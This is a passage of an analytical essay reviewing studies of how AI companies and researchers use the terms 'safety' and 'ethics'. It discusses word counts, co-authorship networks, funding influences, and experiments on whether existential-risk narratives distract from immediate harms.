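A family can sue over a harm whatever the industry calls it, and a company may fix its chatbot out of decency or embarrassment. The term matters more when the company is deciding whether to delay a release. Companies made their strongest promises to withhold or stop developing a model under the terms "responsible scaling" and "frontier AI", which generally don't cover harms like the boy's. The terms that do, such as "guardrails" and "red teaming", mostly refer to work a company does to prepare a model for release.

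### Who answers for the harm

De and colleagues asked who OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say is responsible for safety. They searched the companies' websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company. After filtering, they had 75 documents: 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. They then used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that looks for ways language creates or protects power.

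Researchers found that AI companies spread responsibility widely. Google described companies and developers as "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", but also wanted guidance from governments and civil society. It warned that users might trust an AI system more than they should, and its usage policy listed what they must not do. OpenAI wrote that despite extensive testing it couldn't predict all the ways people would abuse its technology. Anthropic urged governments to act promptly, and wanted any rules to be "as surgical as possible".

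All of this concerns what people should do before anyone gets hurt. De and colleagues distinguish it from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm after it happens. They found that the companies left accountability unclear. In the boy's case, the company could point to its tests, the boy's misplaced trust and the lack of a law, and his parents would still not know who had to answer for the injury.

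That finding is useful, but silence about accountability on a company's website is weak evidence that the company is trying to avoid it. Courts decide who is liable, and few companies in any industry would announce in advance that they will pay. Google advised governments not to change liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law was failing, which assumes that existing law still applies. De and colleagues had no documents from carmakers or drug companies for comparison, so they can't show that AI companies are unusually vague.

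The method also makes some conclusions hard to test. Google wrote that leaving certain highly consequential uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as a way for Google to strengthen its authority over everything else by presenting those uses as exceptions. They may be right, but if Google had claimed the authority to decide those cases too, the same method would presumably have led them to a similar conclusion.

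De and colleagues make a more persuasive point about comparisons with other industries, which they think lend AI companies legitimacy. Anthropic, for example, likened the testing of AI to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. Readers could also use the comparison to criticize the companies, because a nuclear operator or an aircraft maker can't decide for itself that its product has passed.

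De and colleagues describe their readings as interpretive and not generalizable. They studied only public documents, which can't show how the companies behave when someone gets hurt.

### Counting OpenAI's words

Wilfley and colleagues used a method that requires less judgment. They collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025 and counted how often certain words appeared, grouping variants such as "safe" and "safely".

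| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| Trustworthy | 5 | 3 | 32 | 51 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

"Ethics" and its variants appeared in only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%, and 11 of those used the word once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer, formerly "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the text.

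These are raw yearly counts, which also rise when a company publishes more articles or longer ones. Comparing two words within the same year avoids that problem. OpenAI used "safe" and its variants about 1.1 times as often as "alignment" in 2022 (64 ÷ 57) and about 17 times as often in 2024 (687 ÷ 40). Larger output can't be the whole explanation, because between 2022 and 2023 the count for "alignment" fell while the count for "safe" rose sixfold.

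Word counts also don't separate a word's different meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, before OpenAI said much about government. Most of those mentions used the word in its reinforcement learning sense, the rule by which a program chooses its next action. In 2024 the word appeared 122 times and often referred to rules for using AI or proposals for regulating it. Some of the mentions of "safety" in 2019 came from Safety Gym, a set of tests that OpenAI had released.

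OpenAI used "ethics" more often in research publications, where 31 of 180 (17.2%) contained some form of the word. Two of the three that used it most were "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" and "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", which OpenAI staff wrote with outsiders. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that working with academics gave OpenAI stronger reasons to discuss ethics. Another possible explanation is that the academics wrote the passages that mention ethics.

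Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that their results show significant ethics washing. The first conclusion fits the counts reasonably well. The second is odd because OpenAI almost never uses the word "ethics", so it can hardly be using the word to improve its reputation. "Safetywashing" would be a better name for the charge, but proving it would require comparing what OpenAI wrote about safety with what it did. The counts also can't show that OpenAI neglected bias or privacy, since it could have worked on both and called the work safety.

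### What researchers publish

Research papers are a closer record of attention because each one takes months of work, so the separation that Roytburg and Miller found between safety and ethics researchers is more than a difference in wording. However, they used wording to assign researchers to the two fields. Their safety terms included "red teaming" and "guardrails", and their ethics terms included "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI". A researcher who tested a chatbot for racist answers could end up in either field, depending on whether they called the test red teaming or a bias audit in their paper.

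Roytburg and Miller knew that keywords alone were unreliable. On 225 papers they had labeled by hand, the keywords found about 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also wrongly flagged 41% and 56% of papers. The researchers therefore had a language model check each paper's main topic. As examples, their instructions listed a method for making language models produce less harmful content under safety and a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms under ethics, though other people might have put both under safety.

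They also measured how many co-authorship steps separated pairs of researchers. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who only share a co-author are two steps apart.

| Pair of researchers | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, with the labels shuffled at random | 21.5% |

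Pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were less connected than expected by chance, which supports the claim of a divide. But they were slightly better connected than pairs of ethics researchers, so part of the distance seems to arise because ethics researchers are weakly connected to one another.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and they warn that a few people hold the two fields together. This warning needs some qualification, because the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels. A small number of very well-connected people would probably link almost any two groups in this network.

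Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". To find out where research on harm to Black people appears, they used language models to help sort, by topic, 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290.

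Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The gap between 11% and 78% comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the language model to put each paper in only one category. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A study of the boy and his chatbot would probably have counted as ethics. Silva and Oduro call their definitions a design choice, and they chose the narrow definition of safety because they consider it dominant. Their results show what researchers do under that definition, so they can't establish that the definition is right about the field.

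The growth in safety papers is harder to dismiss because the definition stayed the same throughout, but its cause is less certain. Safety research might have grown quickly whatever it was called, since there were few highly capable systems to align or secure in 2020 and many in 2025.

### Who sets the priorities

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the safety community sustains itself. They describe it as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

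They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company because she wants to reduce the risks. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the forums. By the time she chooses a research project, the people she trusts have told her which problems are important, although nobody has ordered her to care more about extinction than about discrimination. People like her then carry these priorities into companies, universities and policy organizations.

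Money strengthened the community. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to many of the community's organizations and projects. The fund dissolved within a year, when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues report that the community remained strong. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they also found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon risked producing a monoculture.

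In this account, industry is only one of several influences on the field's scope. The reading groups, forums and prizes recruited people for a cause that began outside the companies, though the companies then hired many of them. Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics researchers in the same depth. Those researchers have their own conferences and shared terms, and may also pass on their priorities through trusted colleagues.

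The cost of research may matter as much as the culture. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. With $300,000, a funder could pay for one study that follows teenagers who use chatbots, or for at least 300 papers that test chatbots' answers. A funder who counts publications will choose the papers, even if everyone agrees that the boy's injury is a safety matter.

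Philanthropy aimed at extreme risks from AI also focuses unusually heavily on technical problems, such as opaque models, according to the book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*. Until recently, large AI companies concentrated on what models can do rather than on how people use them, and their papers tend to get more citations than academic ones. Younger researchers therefore have several reasons to study models instead of people, and only some of them relate to the meaning of "safety".

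### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The studies of OpenAI's vocabulary and the companies' documents cover only wording. Roytburg and Miller, and Silva and Oduro, measured what researchers publish and with whom, but not why. Ahmed and colleagues offer a plausible account of the causes but do not test it against other explanations. An experiment can test a cause directly because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads.

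*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run in the first half of 2024. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be.

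Participants who read headlines about extinction mostly did not worry less about immediate harms, so the headlines do not appear to have distracted them. In the first experiment, they rated AI as 0.28 points more capable of causing existential harm on a five-point scale, and 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third and largest experiment, the effect on ratings of existential harm was similar, but the effect on ratings of immediate harm was too weak to rule out chance. Participants considered immediate harms likelier than existential ones whether or not they had read the headlines.

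In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, enough that some would appear significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, this result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The drop did not appear in the third experiment.

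The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, the idea that alarming headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about funders. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends more of its budget on one has less left for the other. The experiments also measured opinions after one set of headlines, whereas a funder may have read about extinction and discussed it with colleagues for years.

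Hoes and Gilardi's findings have slightly more bearing on legislators, who pay attention to what voters worry about. If voters stay concerned about discrimination despite talk of extinction, politicians have little reason to think discrimination has become an unpopular subject. But legislators also listen to lobbyists, experts and their own staff, and Hoes and Gilardi tested none of this. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is more careful than the paper's title.

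*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the result as evidence about individuals, which does not settle how institutions set agendas and spend money. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

Showing that talk of extinction distracts institutions would take several steps. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. They suggest that the timing is more simply explained if ChatGPT caused the rush of investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, somebody would still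 have to show that the investment reduced work on present harms. They accept that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from such harms, but ask whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more readily than messages about extinction. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign or design campaigns, so they have a practical interest in the result, but it agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi's participants said about immediate harms.

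Both experiments changed which danger people read about, so neither can isolate the effect of a label. To do that, researchers would have to keep the danger the same and change only its name. They could give all participants the same account of the boy and his chatbot, call it a "safety failure" for half of them and an "ethics failure" for the other half, and ask each person to divide a fixed budget between preventing such cases and preventing AI-assisted weapons. If the participants were grant officers or legislative staff, the result would also be some evidence about the people who make those choices.
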